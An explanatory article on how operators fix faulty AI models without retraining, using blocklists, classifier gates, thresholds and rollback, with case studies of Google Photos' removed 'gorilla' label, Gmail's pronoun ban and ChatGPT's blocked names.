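# Fixing AI model failures without retraining: blocklists, lookups, classifier gates and input control

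## Where a failing model can be fixed without retraining it

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Training adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of numbers inside it, until its answers fit the examples. Once the model is in a product, the weights normally stay fixed, and the same kind of input keeps producing the same kind of answer, right or wrong. When an answer turns out to be harmful or embarrassing, the operators can retrain the model, which means changing its weights with further training, usually on new or corrected data. They can also leave the model alone and change what surrounds it by deleting a label, storing a correction, adding a second model as a check, or limiting what users can do.

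*Faulty or Ready?* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2023), a study of how practitioners handle faults in image-recognition models, distinguishes a "failure", the wrong behaviour that someone observes, from a "bug", its root cause, which may lie in the training data or the model's design. A change around the model can stop a failure, but it leaves the weights as they were, so the bug can still cause failures on any input that the change does not cover.

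### The path of a request

Suppose someone uses a photo app to photograph a black dog on a dark sofa. The app resizes the picture and passes it to the main model, the deployed model whose failure needs fixing. The model scores every label it has, giving 0.48 to "bear", 0.41 to "dog", and low scores to the rest. Ordinary code then picks the label with the highest score and shows the user "bear". The operators can step in at nearly every point in this process.

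| Point in the path | Remedy | What the operators do | Result for the dog photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | Input control | Make sure that what reaches the model resembles what it handles well | The app finds the photo too dark and asks for another |
| Alongside the input | System prompt | Edit the standing instructions that a language model reads before every conversation | None: an image labeller has no system prompt |
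| The set of possible answers | Change to the output space | Remove, merge or rename answers | With "bear" gone, "dog" has the highest score |
| Beside the model | Lookup | Store an input with its correct answer, and use that answer when the input matches | The app returns "dog" for this photo |
| Between answer and screen | Rule layer | Write code that changes or withholds certain answers | The app drops "bear" for photos taken indoors |
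| Before or after the model | Classifier gate | Add a separate model that decides whether a request or answer may pass | The gate scores "bear" as doubtful and the app shows no label |
| In place of an automatic answer | Deferral | Hand the case to a person | A reviewer picks "dog" |
| On the screen | Interface change | Alter what users see or can do | The app shows "bear?" with a button for corrections |
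| The model version | Rollback | Replace the faulty version with an earlier one | Last month's version returns "dog" |

Removing "bear" is one of the easiest changes in the table, but it means no photo of a real bear will get that label either. Merging answers loses less information. One team interviewed for *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018) had an image captioner that kept labelling female doctors as nurses. The team replaced both "nurse" and "doctor" with "healthcare professional", which stopped the insulting captions but left the captioner unable to tell the two jobs apart. Other interviewees reported that censoring particular outputs had harmed some groups of users in new ways.

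The same fix can apply at different points in different systems. A photo labeller chooses from a finite list of answers, so a blocklist (a list of labels, words or strings that the system must not return or accept) shortens that list. A language model composes its answer piece by piece and has no such list, so a blocklist usually works as a rule on the text, stopping anything that contains a listed string, including acceptable sentences.

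Operators of language models tend to use several of these remedies together. Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models*, written for companies that build products on rented models, recommends content filters, a carefully written system prompt, limits on input and output length, prewritten answers to awkward questions and a rollback plan. For unforeseen harms, it advises blocking the offending prompts and responses as close to real time as possible, then investigating and developing a long-term solution. The block is meant to be temporary, though it may never be replaced.

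### Why teams leave the weights alone

Retraining takes time, and its schedule often has little to do with the fault. In *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 engineers who maintain models in companies. Several said they ordinarily respond to a fault with hand-written filters. The 18 engineers' teams retrained anywhere from hourly to every few months, and none reported a scientific method for choosing the interval. Frequent retraining helps only if the new data contain the right answers. One engineer, whose model kept missing a single name, decided against retraining because the team would have had to relabel all the training data.

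Some operators have to fix a failing model without retraining it. Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025) surveyed 30 practitioners for *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, and 11 had used models that another company runs and that they reach over a network. A customer in that position may have no access to the model's weights.

Training on new labelled data can also teach a model the wrong lesson. *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that rates restaurant reviews and misreads "the bomb", which is slang for excellent. A rule that swaps "bomb" for "good" would turn a report of explosives in a restaurant into praise. Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a modest set of new examples, can go wrong similarly. If most of the new examples use the slang, the model may come to treat the word as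 always positive. In the paper's experiments, fine-tuning needed as many as 100 labelled examples to match a handful of one-sentence corrections, and it sometimes fixed one bug while introducing others. A hundred examples is not much for one known fault, but the work grows when nobody knows which of the old examples caused the trouble.

A newly trained model may also still have the fault. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces several models' habit of putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors to a scoring signal used in training. The signal was meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, but it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, but the habit spread to answers given without it, and outputs containing the words turned up in later training data.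 OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the signal and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. For Codex, its programming tool, OpenAI added a line to the model's standing instructions to suppress these mentions.

The last worry is that retraining will break something that worked. Researchers call a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) counts negative flips as a share of all cases. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) counts them as a share of the cases the old model got right, which gives a larger number. Sheng and Lu compared successive versions of small open language models. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, moving from version 0.2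 to 0.3 of a Mistral model raised the overall score by 12.7 percentage points, but the new version failed 132 of the 559 problems that the old one had solved. Qwen3 failed 31 of the 1,196 problems that Qwen2.5 had solved.

Those figures probably overstate the danger of a narrow repair, since a new version changes far more than one behaviour. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 30 combinations of model and further training. After correcting for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests, it found mostly low to moderate losses, with larger ones in questions about culture and general knowledge. Losses can also differ widely between model families. In *CapTrack* (2026), which measured side effects of specialist training, a score for how fully models answered fell by 0.9% for Qwen models after fine-tuning, against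 14.1% for Llama and 18.5% for Gemma. A team cannot know in advance how large the loss will be, so every retrained model needs testing on the things it already did well. Some practitioners in *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* had seen measurements improve while users noticed that their own case had got worse, so several teams preferred many local "band-aid" fixes.

An operator can also keep a fallback, such as the old version, a weaker model or a simpler method, to answer when the main model is not allowed to. Sheng and Lu used signals that compare the old and new versions of a model to pick out the riskiest tenth of requests, then sent those to the old version. Across three tests, accuracy changed by −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 percentage points. Rerouting loses the new model's correct answers as well as its errors. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, so even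 the one clear gain is tentative.

Developers can use retraining and outside fixes together. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), they increasingly combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage.

### What counts as "without retraining"

"Without retraining" means only that the main model's weights stay as they are. Other parts of the system may still need plenty of training. A classifier gate, for example, is itself trained on labelled examples and has its own bugs, and its owners may have to retrain it when the requests change. Removing the label "bear" from an image labeller takes no training, but the labeller cannot return "alpaca" until it has an output for alpacas, and adding one usually means training at least a small part of the system on pictures of them. Rollback replaces the complete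 set of weights with an older one, without training either.

Murty and colleagues' own method straddles the line. A developer writes a correction as a sentence with a condition and a consequence, such as "if food is described as the bomb, then food is good". One added component estimates the probability *g* that the condition holds for a given review. Another produces a revised prediction *I* that takes the consequence into account. With *f* as the original prediction, the system returns

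*g* × *I* + (1 − *g*) × *f*

Suppose the original model gives both a taco review and a bomb report a 0.2 chance of being positive, and the revised prediction is 0.95. If *g* is 0.9 for the taco review, the result is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875, and the review now counts as positive. If *g* is 0.05 for the bomb report, the result is about 0.24, close to the original 0.2. The developers have to train the two components once before release, which also changes the model. After that, they can add each correction by writing a sentence and withdraw it by deleting that sentence.

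### Two kinds of error, and the threshold between them

Gates and many rules act on a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold, the score above which they act. Suppose the photo app's operators add a gate that scores each label from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be wrong, and withholds the label if the score is above 0.5. The main model labels 1,000 photos and gets 100 of them wrong. The counts, again invented, come out like this:

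| | Label is wrong | Label is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gate withholds it | 90 true positives | 60 false positives |
| Gate lets it through | 10 false negatives | 840 true negatives |

"Positive" means the gate fired. A false positive is a harmless or correct item that the gate blocks or flags, in this case a correct label that the user never sees. A false negative is a harmful or wrong item that the gate lets through.

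Precision is the share of blocked labels that were wrong, here 90 out of 150, or 60%. Recall is the share of wrong labels that the gate caught, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Google's machine-learning course uses these standard definitions and adds the false positive rate, the share of correct labels that the gate blocked, here 60 out of 900, or 6.7%. An operator could truthfully report those 60 labels as 40% of everything blocked or as 6.7% of all correct labels, and the two figures would leave very different impressions. Precision also falls when errors are rare.

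Raising the threshold makes the gate fire less often:

| Threshold | Wrong labels caught | Wrong labels shown | Correct labels withheld | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 60 | 60% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 10 | 88% | 70% |
| 0.95 | 45 | 55 | 5 | 90% | 45% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 restores 50 correct labels and lets through 20 more wrong ones. Raising it further to 0.95 restores only five more correct labels and lets through another 25 wrong ones. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* warns against treating 0.5 as the natural setting when one kind of mistake costs more than the other. A threshold of 0.8 looks sensible if a wrong label would merely be silly, but if it could be a racial insult, the operators may stay at 0.5 and accept the 60 missing labels, or set the threshold lower still.

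Raising the threshold never adds false positives on the same data, but it can lower precision. In a worked example from Stanford's machine learning course CS229, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 loses two true positives without removing any false positives, so precision falls from 9/11 (82%) to 7/9 (78%). Only a gate that separates good items from bad more cleanly reduces both false positives and false negatives.

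### What to ask of a fix

The errors a fix catches and the correct answers it wrongly blocks are harder to count in a live product than in a table of results. Nobody has marked every answer in the product as right or wrong, and a user who gets no label may not know that one was withheld.

It also matters who noticed the fault and how quickly the fix arrived, since speed is the main argument for leaving the weights alone. Of the 30 respondents in Abdelkader and colleagues' study, 19 named silent failure, a wrong answer with no error message, as a problem, more than named any other. Asked how they find out that a model is going wrong, 19 mentioned user feedback and 16 mentioned monitoring tools. The sample is small and the researchers recruited it largely through their own networks, but the answers suggest that users are often the ones who find the failures.

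These fixes also need upkeep. A stored correction can go out of date, and a gate needs updating as new kinds of request appear. Somebody has to decide when to unblock a word, which is hard if the person who blocked it has left without recording why.

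## Google Photos and the removal of the label "gorilla"

Google Photos stores people's pictures and lets users search them by content. In June 2015 the app labelled two Black people "gorillas", and Google soon stopped it from giving that label to any photo. In 2023 a search for gorillas still found no pictures of them.

An image classifier produces the labels. *Improving Photo Search* (Rosenberg, 2013) describes the version that Google launched two years before the app. Google's engineers began with about 2,000 kinds of thing that people often photograph, trained the classifier on some 5,000 web images of each, and kept the 1,100 most precise labels. Dropping unreliable labels was therefore routine before anyone complained. Each label referred to a concept with its own code, which kept the animal called "jaguar" separate from the car maker. Rosenberg noted with approval that the remaining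 mistakes were ones a person might make, such as tagging a donkey as a dog or a banana slug as a snake. But such a mistake is harmful if the label is an insult, and racists have long compared Black people to apes.

### The report and the first fixes

On 28 June 2015, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old programmer in Brooklyn, was scrolling through pictures that Google Photos had just sorted into groups when he found a series of photos of himself and a friend under "Gorillas". The app had correctly labelled skyscrapers, bikes and his brother's graduation. He posted a screenshot on Twitter. According to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*, Yonatan Zunger, a senior engineer at Google, replied about two hours later to ask for access to the account's data, and said a couple of hours after that that a fix was in the works. Google told CBS News it was "appalled and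 genuinely sorry". WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015) puts the time from complaint to resolution at under 14 hours.

USA Today's *Google Photos labeled black people 'gorillas'* (2015) reports that after the first fix failed, Google decided not to tag any photo "gorilla". The article does not describe the first fix. Zunger also promised longer-term work on which words to be careful about in photos of people, and on better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

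Flickr, a photo-sharing site then owned by Yahoo, had the same problem a month earlier, when its new automatic tagging system labeled a Black man and a white woman as apes. Flickr apparently removed the word "ape" from its tags altogether, according to The Guardian's *Google's solution to accidental algorithmic racism* (2018).

### What later tests found

In 2018 the magazine WIRED ran more than 40,000 animal images through Google Photos and searched for the animals by name. Đuđić Kalinin's *There, I fixed it* reports that the app easily found pandas and poodles. It also found baboons, gibbons, marmosets and orangutans, but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it had removed these four terms from searches and image tags because of the 2015 incident. Đuđić Kalinin adds that Google removed only "gorilla" in 2015 and the other three words later.

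In the same test, Google Lens, an app that identifies objects in a phone camera's view, did not recognise gorillas either. Google Assistant did, and so did Cloud Vision, the image-recognition service that Google sells to businesses. Google evidently had software that could identify gorillas and had decided which products would show the result.

WIRED also searched for terms describing people. "African American" returned only a photo of a grazing antelope, while "black man" and "black woman" returned black-and-white photos of people. Đuđić Kalinin interprets this as a further restriction, but a classifier that never had labels for race might give similar results.

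The New York Times repeated the test in 2023 with a much smaller collection, 44 images of people, animals and everyday objects. Google Photos found the cats and kangaroos but returned nothing for gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, according to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas*.

| Search in Google Photos | WIRED, 2018 | New York Times, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
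| Gorilla | Nothing | Nothing |
| Chimpanzee | Nothing | Nothing |
| Monkey | Nothing | Nothing |
| Baboon | Found | Nothing |
| Orangutan | Found | Nothing |

The last two rows suggest that Google lengthened the list between the tests. With so few pictures, one of those blanks could be an ordinary miss. But a Google spokesman told the newspaper that the company prevented the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape, which would include orangutans and baboons.

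The newspaper tested the same pictures on three rival services. Apple Photos also found particular animals but missed most primates. A search for "gorilla" did return pictures containing the printed word, such as one of a roll of Gorilla Tape, because Apple's software reads text as well as recognising objects. Apple declined to comment, so its reason for the gap is a guess. The gap was not new. In *Can't find monkeys in photos on my device* (2019), a post on Apple's support forum, an iPhone owner complained that searching for "monkey" found nothing, while "animals" brought up the monkey pictures along with all the other animals.

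The results for Microsoft and Amazon are less informative. According to the AI Incident Database's record of the test, *Incident 587*, Microsoft's OneDrive found no animals of any kind and Amazon Photos applied its labels too broadly. OneDrive's failure to find primates is therefore not evidence of a block on them.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of these searches since 2023, and both Google and Apple have changed how their photo search works since then. Google has added Ask Photos, which uses its Gemini language models to answer questions such as which animals someone saw on a trip. A language model has no fixed list of labels, so deleting a label would not stop it from writing "gorilla". But Ask Photos also uses parts of the older search to speed up simple queries such as "dogs". After complaints, Google promised a switch that brings the older search back, as reported in Ars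 Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026).

Shah (2026) reports in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* that users complain Ask Photos struggles to find a picture of a monkey at the zoo. The old block might be responsible, but the same users say the feature fails at many other simple tasks. Apple announced in June 2026 that it had rebuilt the index behind search in Photos and other apps, according to MacRumors' *Apple Rebuilds Search Infrastructure Across Platforms* (2026). It is unclear whether a search for "gorilla" now works in either company's app.

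### How a label disappears

In the simplest design, a classifier's scores for all its labels add up to 1, and the app shows the top label if its score passes a threshold. In an invented example, a photo of a person gets 0.62 for "gorilla" and 0.20 for "chimpanzee", and the remaining labels share 0.18. With a threshold of 0.5, the app would show "gorilla". The operators can remove the label at any of three stages, with different results.

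| Stage | What the operators do | What happens to the photo |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Make the app ignore the typed word "gorilla" | It keeps its "gorilla" tag, but nobody can find it with that word |
| Tagging | Throw the tag away after the scoring | It gets no label, because "chimpanzee" has only 0.20 |
| Scores | Delete "gorilla" and rescale the other scores so that they again add up to 1 | It gets the label "chimpanzee", which now has 0.53 |

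Changing search alone would not have helped Alciné, who never typed the word "gorilla". He saw it as the heading of a group of photos that the app had created automatically.

The 0.53 comes from dividing each remaining score by whatever the deleted label leaves behind:

*new score* = *old score* ÷ (1 − *score of the deleted label*)

The rescaled score for "chimpanzee" is 0.20 ÷ 0.38, or about 0.53. The picture looks no more like a chimpanzee than before, but the label now passes the threshold, so the app shows another insulting label. Deleting "chimpanzee" as well leaves scores that total 0.18. If "monkey" had 0.10 of that, its new score would be 0.10 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.56, and the app would show "monkey". An operator who rescales therefore has to block all the related labels at once. Comparing the original scores with the threshold avoids this problem, because "chimpanzee" stays at 0.20,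 below the threshold.

Google's tools for outside developers offer the simpler kind of removal. Google's *Image classification task guide* describes a "denylist", a set of category names that the software filters out of the results, and a setting that rejects any result below a chosen score. A denylist need not change the scores of the remaining labels.

Many photo services attach several labels to one picture and score each label separately, so the scores need not add up to 1 and deleting one label leaves the others unchanged. Related labels can still cause trouble, because a picture that scores high for "gorilla" will often score high for other apes too. WIRED's test suggests this may have happened. Gizmodo noted that pictures of the blocked animals still turned up under related terms such as "zoo", "jungle" and "baboon". Some of those matches may have been correct, since a baboon is a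 monkey, but a gorilla that turns up under "baboon" shows how a mistake can move to the closest label still in use. Google has not explained why it blocked the extra words, but either mechanism would have been a reason to do so.

Deleting the concept behind "gorilla" removes it under every synonym and in every language, while a block on typed words stops only the words on the list. In August 2026 a user reported that Google Photos returned nothing for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" or "joints", in both the older search and Ask Photos, but that "hemp" returned the pictures the user wanted. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) suggests that safety filters designed for chatbots may be the cause, though this would not explain why the older search also failed. If the report is right, the pictures were still in the index and the block applied only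 to the words typed into the search box.

### Whether the removal was worth it

Blocking the label ends this one insult at the cost of every correct use of the word, and leaves the underlying confusion in place.

Google's spokesman defended the removal by telling The New York Times that the benefit of the label "does not outweigh the risk of harm". As a hypothetical example, suppose that users upload a billion photos of people and 100,000 of gorillas, and that the classifier finds 90% of the gorillas and mistakes one person in 100 million for one. Restoring the label would correctly tag 90,000 photos of gorillas, but it would also insultingly tag ten photos of people as gorillas. This would be worthwhile only if one insult did less harm than 9,000 correct tags did good, and a company could reasonably decide that it does more. The number of insults would also grow with the size of the collection.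 Shah says the service holds trillions of files, and at the same error rate every trillion photos of people would produce 10,000 insults.

Even a much improved classifier might not justify restoring the label, because better training would lower the error rate but could not bring it to zero. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told WNYC in 2015 that a machine would need thousands or millions of examples to learn all the types of error that people might find offensive, and that companies would have to accept some mistakes.

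Critics reply that Google left the cause in place. The Markup's *Can Big Tech Fix Its Racist Algorithms?* (2020) says the company "only patched over the problem". Gizmodo complained that nobody outside Google could tell whether the software had become any better at distinguishing people from animals, because the label that would reveal a mistake no longer appeared. Google could answer that by privately running the classifier on photos of people and publishing how often "gorilla" was the top label.

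The stronger evidence for the critics is that similar errors have appeared under labels that remained in use. *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Kayser-Bril's investigation for the research group AlgorithmWatch, began with an iPhone that had filed pictures of Black people under "Animal". Kayser-Bril then tested two versions of a cartoon image that differed in the characters' skin tone. Apple's software labelled both "People" but added "Animals" only to the darker version, and Google's Cloud Vision added "Mammals" only to the darker one. For most of the other cartoon characters tested, darkening the skin was enough to make Cloud Vision label them as animals. The test used drawings, and Apple's labels were erratic in general, as the software had also labelled a white colleague's children "Animal". Still, the same picture got a worse label when the skin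 was darker, and Google called the result unacceptable.

For those labels, returning a broader class instead of none would not solve the problem, because "animal" is no less insulting than "gorilla" when the picture shows a person.

Removing a label is not always practical. In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), the photographer William Damien describes searching an iPhone for "dog" and getting a portrait of his late grandmother, a Ghanaian woman who had lived past 100. It was one of many pictures of her in the library, a black-and-white photograph he had edited to bring out her dark skin. Apple could hardly delete "dog", because many people, including Damien, search for it. He wanted a way to mark this one result as wrong. Without it, the picture would keep appearing under "dog" unless he deleted it.

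Google has handled at least one other dangerous label without removing it. In 2020 AlgorithmWatch showed that Google's software labelled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer "gun", and the same hand with a light overlay "tool". Google apologised and raised the confidence threshold for "gun", so that the label appears only when the software is highly certain. The software can still label real guns in clear pictures, but it can also still mislabel other objects when it is highly certain, a risk Google presumably considered too great with "gorilla".

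Another option, based on Zunger's idea of words to be careful about in photos of people, is to withhold primate labels whenever the app detects a face. The app could still apply the gorilla label to photos that contain only gorillas. But the rule would depend on the face detector, and the other item on Zunger's list was better recognition of dark-skinned faces, so the rule would be least reliable for the people it was meant to protect.

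PetaPixel reports that Google attributed the confusion to too few photos of Black people in the training data. Kayser-Bril lists this as one of several possible causes, along with prejudiced tagging by the people who labelled the images, and argues that nobody can identify the causes without an independent audit.

### Gmail's missing pronouns

Google made a similar removal in Smart Compose, a Gmail feature that suggests how to finish a sentence. In January 2018, a few months before its launch, a Google research scientist typed "I am meeting an investor next week" and got the suggestion "Do you want to meet him?" The software had learned from billions of sentences in which investors were mostly men. *Fearful of bias, Google blocks gender-based pronouns from new AI tool* (Dave, 2018) reports that the team of about 15 engineers and designers tried several workarounds, but none was both unbiased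 and worthwhile. They then banned gendered pronouns, so after "I love", Gmail might suggest "you" or "it" but never "him" or "her".

Google told Mashable that the ban was in place when Smart Compose launched in May 2018, so the company caught this fault in testing, whereas it had learned of the Google Photos fault from a user. Product manager Paul Lambert told Dave that the ban affected fewer than 1% of the cases in which Smart Compose would have proposed something. That figure measures how often the rule applied, including to suggestions that would have been right. For example, the ban blocks "her" in an email about someone's sister, where it would be a safe guess.

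A missing suggestion in Smart Compose matters less than a missing label in a photo library. The email writer has to type one short word, while someone looking for a gorilla picture may have to scroll through years of photos. Smart Compose also only has to offer a phrase when it has a good one, whereas a chatbot has to write the whole answer. A ban on exact strings can stop a chatbot partway through, as happened when ChatGPT could not write certain people's names.

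The pronoun ban covered only one way a suggestion can assume someone's gender. Dave found that Google's and Apple's phone keyboards completed "police" as "policeman". Smart Compose was also about to launch in Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and French, where many adjectives change with the gender of the person they describe, so a list of pronouns would miss more cases. Google already kept swear words, racial slurs, tragic events and the names of business rivals out of its predictive text, and workers outside the United States looked for local problems. Prabhakar Raghavan, who had overseen Gmail's engineering, told Dave that the work needed a lot of human oversight because "in each language, the net of inappropriateness has to cover something different."

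## ChatGPT and the list of names it could not write

In late 2024, ChatGPT users found that the chatbot stopped with an error whenever it was about to write certain people's names. OpenAI had evidently added a blocklist that checked the model's output before users saw it. The blocklist cut off every answer that contained a listed name, whatever the answer was about, whereas Google Photos had lost a few labels.

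### Brian Hood's complaint

The earliest known block was on the name of Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia. In 2005, as chief financial officer of a subsidiary of the country's central bank, Hood discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials and reported it. ChatGPT wrongly named him as the culprit. Hood told The Courier, a local newspaper, that ChatGPT's answers contained whole paragraphs of correct names, dates and places, followed by the claim that he had spent 30 months in jail. Members of the public alerted him to the answers, according to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023), and in April 2023 he threatened to sue.

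Accounts of what followed differ. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reports that OpenAI resolved the matter that same month by agreeing to filter out the false statements. Hood recalls that OpenAI first ignored his lawyers' letter, then replied aggressively and pointed to a disclaimer on its website. By his account, the company corrected the newer version of ChatGPT and made the older one return an error when asked about his past.

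Hood eventually dropped the case because of the cost. OpenAI's changes had helped the company legally by limiting the harm to his reputation, which reduced the damages he could expect to win. Wilding (2024), of the University of Technology Sydney, adds that Hood would have had to prove that the false statements reached enough people to justify a large award.

A reader reported the error about a month after Hood's threat, according to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*. His name was still ending chats in December 2024. If Hood is right that OpenAI had corrected the newer version, the block by then also applied to models that no longer needed it.

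### The names that users found

On 26 November 2024 someone asked on Reddit why ChatGPT could not write "David Mayer". Other users tried more names, and within about a week they had a list of six. 404 Media confirmed two of them, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, in its own tests for *Not Just 'David Mayer'*. Users saw the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and could not continue the conversation. Entrepreneur reported that they could only regenerate the answer, which brought the error back.

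Techdirt and Mind Matters tried to work out who the names belonged to and why OpenAI might have listed them.

| Name | Best-known bearer | Possible reason for the block | Status on 3 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Threatened to sue over a false claim that he had gone to prison | Blocked |
| Jonathan Turley | Law professor at George Washington University | Wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim against him | Blocked |
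| Guido Scorza | Board member of Italy's data protection authority | Described online how to ask OpenAI to delete personal data | Blocked |
| Jonathan Zittrain | Law professor at Harvard | None known | Blocked |
| David Faber | Reporter at the television channel CNBC | None known | Blocked |
| David Mayer | Several people | A mistake, according to OpenAI | Released |

Complaints about ChatGPT do not explain the whole list. Turley told 404 Media that he had never sued OpenAI and that the company had never contacted him. Mark Walters, a radio host who sued OpenAI in 2023, was not on the list when Ars Technica tested his name.

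OpenAI explained only one of the six names. It told The Guardian that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged" David Mayer's name and kept it out of responses. Ars Technica describes a hard-coded filter that began with Hood and exists to stop ChatGPT from making up facts about people. Techdirt objected that this was mostly speculation about motives. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, replied in the comments that OpenAI knew of the reporting and had not disputed it, which is weak evidence for his account. OpenAI's explanation and Ars Technica's are compatible, since one tool could add names to a list that a simple filter then enforces.

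Tests by several news outlets show that the block existed. They also show that it sat outside the model, because the same names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API, which lets developers send requests to its models directly. Nobody outside OpenAI knows why it listed Zittrain and Faber, or whether a person or a program added them.

OpenAI had unblocked "David Mayer" by 3 December, but the other five names still produced the error, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. No later published test seems to show whether those five still do.

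### How the filter stops an answer

ChatGPT streams its answers, showing each word or part of a word as soon as the model produces it. OpenAI has not published its filter, but a string filter on streamed text usually adds each new piece to the text so far and checks whether the result contains anything on the list. The software displays the new piece if there is no match; otherwise, it ends the answer and shows an error.

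Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list and has a pupil called David Mayer. With that name on the blocklist, the answer might run as follows:

| New piece | Text that the software checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Anna | Shown |
| Lee, | Anna Lee, | Shown |
| David | Anna Lee, David | Shown |
| Mayer | Anna Lee, David Mayer | Match: the answer stops |

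The software has to check the accumulated text because the name arrives in two pieces, and neither is on the blocklist by itself. When the second piece completes the match, everything before "Mayer" is already on the screen, so the answer stops midway and the teacher never sees the rest of the class list. An operator could hold back any text that might begin a blocked name, or wait for the whole answer before showing any of it. Either method would keep the half-written name off the screen but delay the output, and the teacher would still not get the full class list.

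One test that 404 Media describes suggests that the software checked the model's answers, whether or not it also checked the questions. When asked to read "reyam divad" from right to left, ChatGPT produced the same error, even though the question contained the name only backwards.

The software compares only characters, so it cannot distinguish a theatre historian called David Mayer from a pupil with the same name. It also cannot distinguish "Brian Hood paid the bribes" from "Brian Hood exposed the bribes", though a gate that judges meaning could. Removing only the name would be less disruptive than ending the chat, but it would not protect Hood. If a user has just asked who Brian Hood is, they would still read a sentence about 30 months in jail as an accusation against him, even with his name blanked out.

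### What the block catches and what it misses

To take invented numbers, suppose ChatGPT would write "Brian Hood" in 1,000 answers a month, and 50 of them would repeat the false claim that he was convicted. Another ten false answers would call him only "the mayor of Hepburn Shire". The filter stops all 1,000 answers that contain the name, so its precision is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. It catches 50 of the 60 false answers, a recall of 83%.

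If a better model replaces the old one and repeats the falsehood in only one of the 1,000 answers, the filter still stops all 1,000, and its precision falls to 0.1%. Something like this may have happened with Hood. Wilding wrote in February 2024 that ChatGPT 4 no longer gave the false account, but reporters found the name still blocked ten months later. As with the label "gorilla", the block hid an improvement that would have justified removing the block.

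The blocklist mostly harms people who have nothing to do with the complaint. One user changed their name in ChatGPT to David Mayer, and the chatbot would not acknowledge it, according to Futurism's *Blame John Mayer*. Techdirt reports that Zittrain had neither threatened to sue nor asked for a block, yet ChatGPT could not discuss his work by name. Anyone who knew a listed name could also trigger the filter on purpose to disrupt someone else's chat.

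The best evidence on falsehoods that a block misses comes from Meta's chatbot. In August 2024 Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, complained that Meta AI was falsely saying he was at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. In the lawsuit *Starbuck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) he alleges that the falsehoods continued for months, and that Meta eventually made the chatbot on its website refuse questions about him. He then asked it, without giving a name, who had got IBM, Walmart and Tractor Supply to change their diversity policies. Meta AI named him, and in its next answer repeated the claim about the riot.

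Both of those answers contained Starbuck's name, so Meta's block seems to have checked the user's question. A filter on the answer, like OpenAI's, would have stopped both, but it would have missed an answer that referred to him only as "he".

Starbuck also alleges that Meta AI's voice feature, which people used through Instagram and Facebook, kept repeating the claim and added that he had pleaded guilty to a crime. A block on one product does not cover others that use the same model, just as OpenAI's block in ChatGPT did not cover its API. Starbuck argues that the refusals made the harm worse, because users would wonder what he had done to get his name banned.

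These are one side's allegations, but Meta conceded part of them. *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta* (Parvini, 2025) quotes an apology from Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, who said that the fix "didn't address the underlying problem".

### The legal pressure, and why the weights are hard to correct

Defamation law lets people sue over published falsehoods that damage their reputation. AI companies warn users that answers may be wrong, but the law professor James Grimmelmann told Parvini that a blanket disclaimer "doesn't fix everything". Repeating a falsehood after a complaint is harder to excuse than stating it once, and Starbuck's suit relies heavily on the nine months that followed his first complaint. Blocking the name is a quick way to stop most of the repetition.

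European data protection law adds a second pressure. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate, and it gives people the right to have wrong data corrected and, in some cases, erased. A company normally has one month to respond, or up to three for complex requests. It can add a name to a blocklist well within that time, but its next training run may come later.

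A language model has no entry for Brian Hood that OpenAI could find and change, as it could in an ordinary database. CNIL, France's data protection regulator, explains in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) that each piece of training data has a diffuse effect on the weights, and that methods for tracing this effect are still being researched. There may also be no incorrect text to delete, because a model that has seen Hood's name in many accurate articles about bribery, charges and court cases can still combine those elements wrongly.

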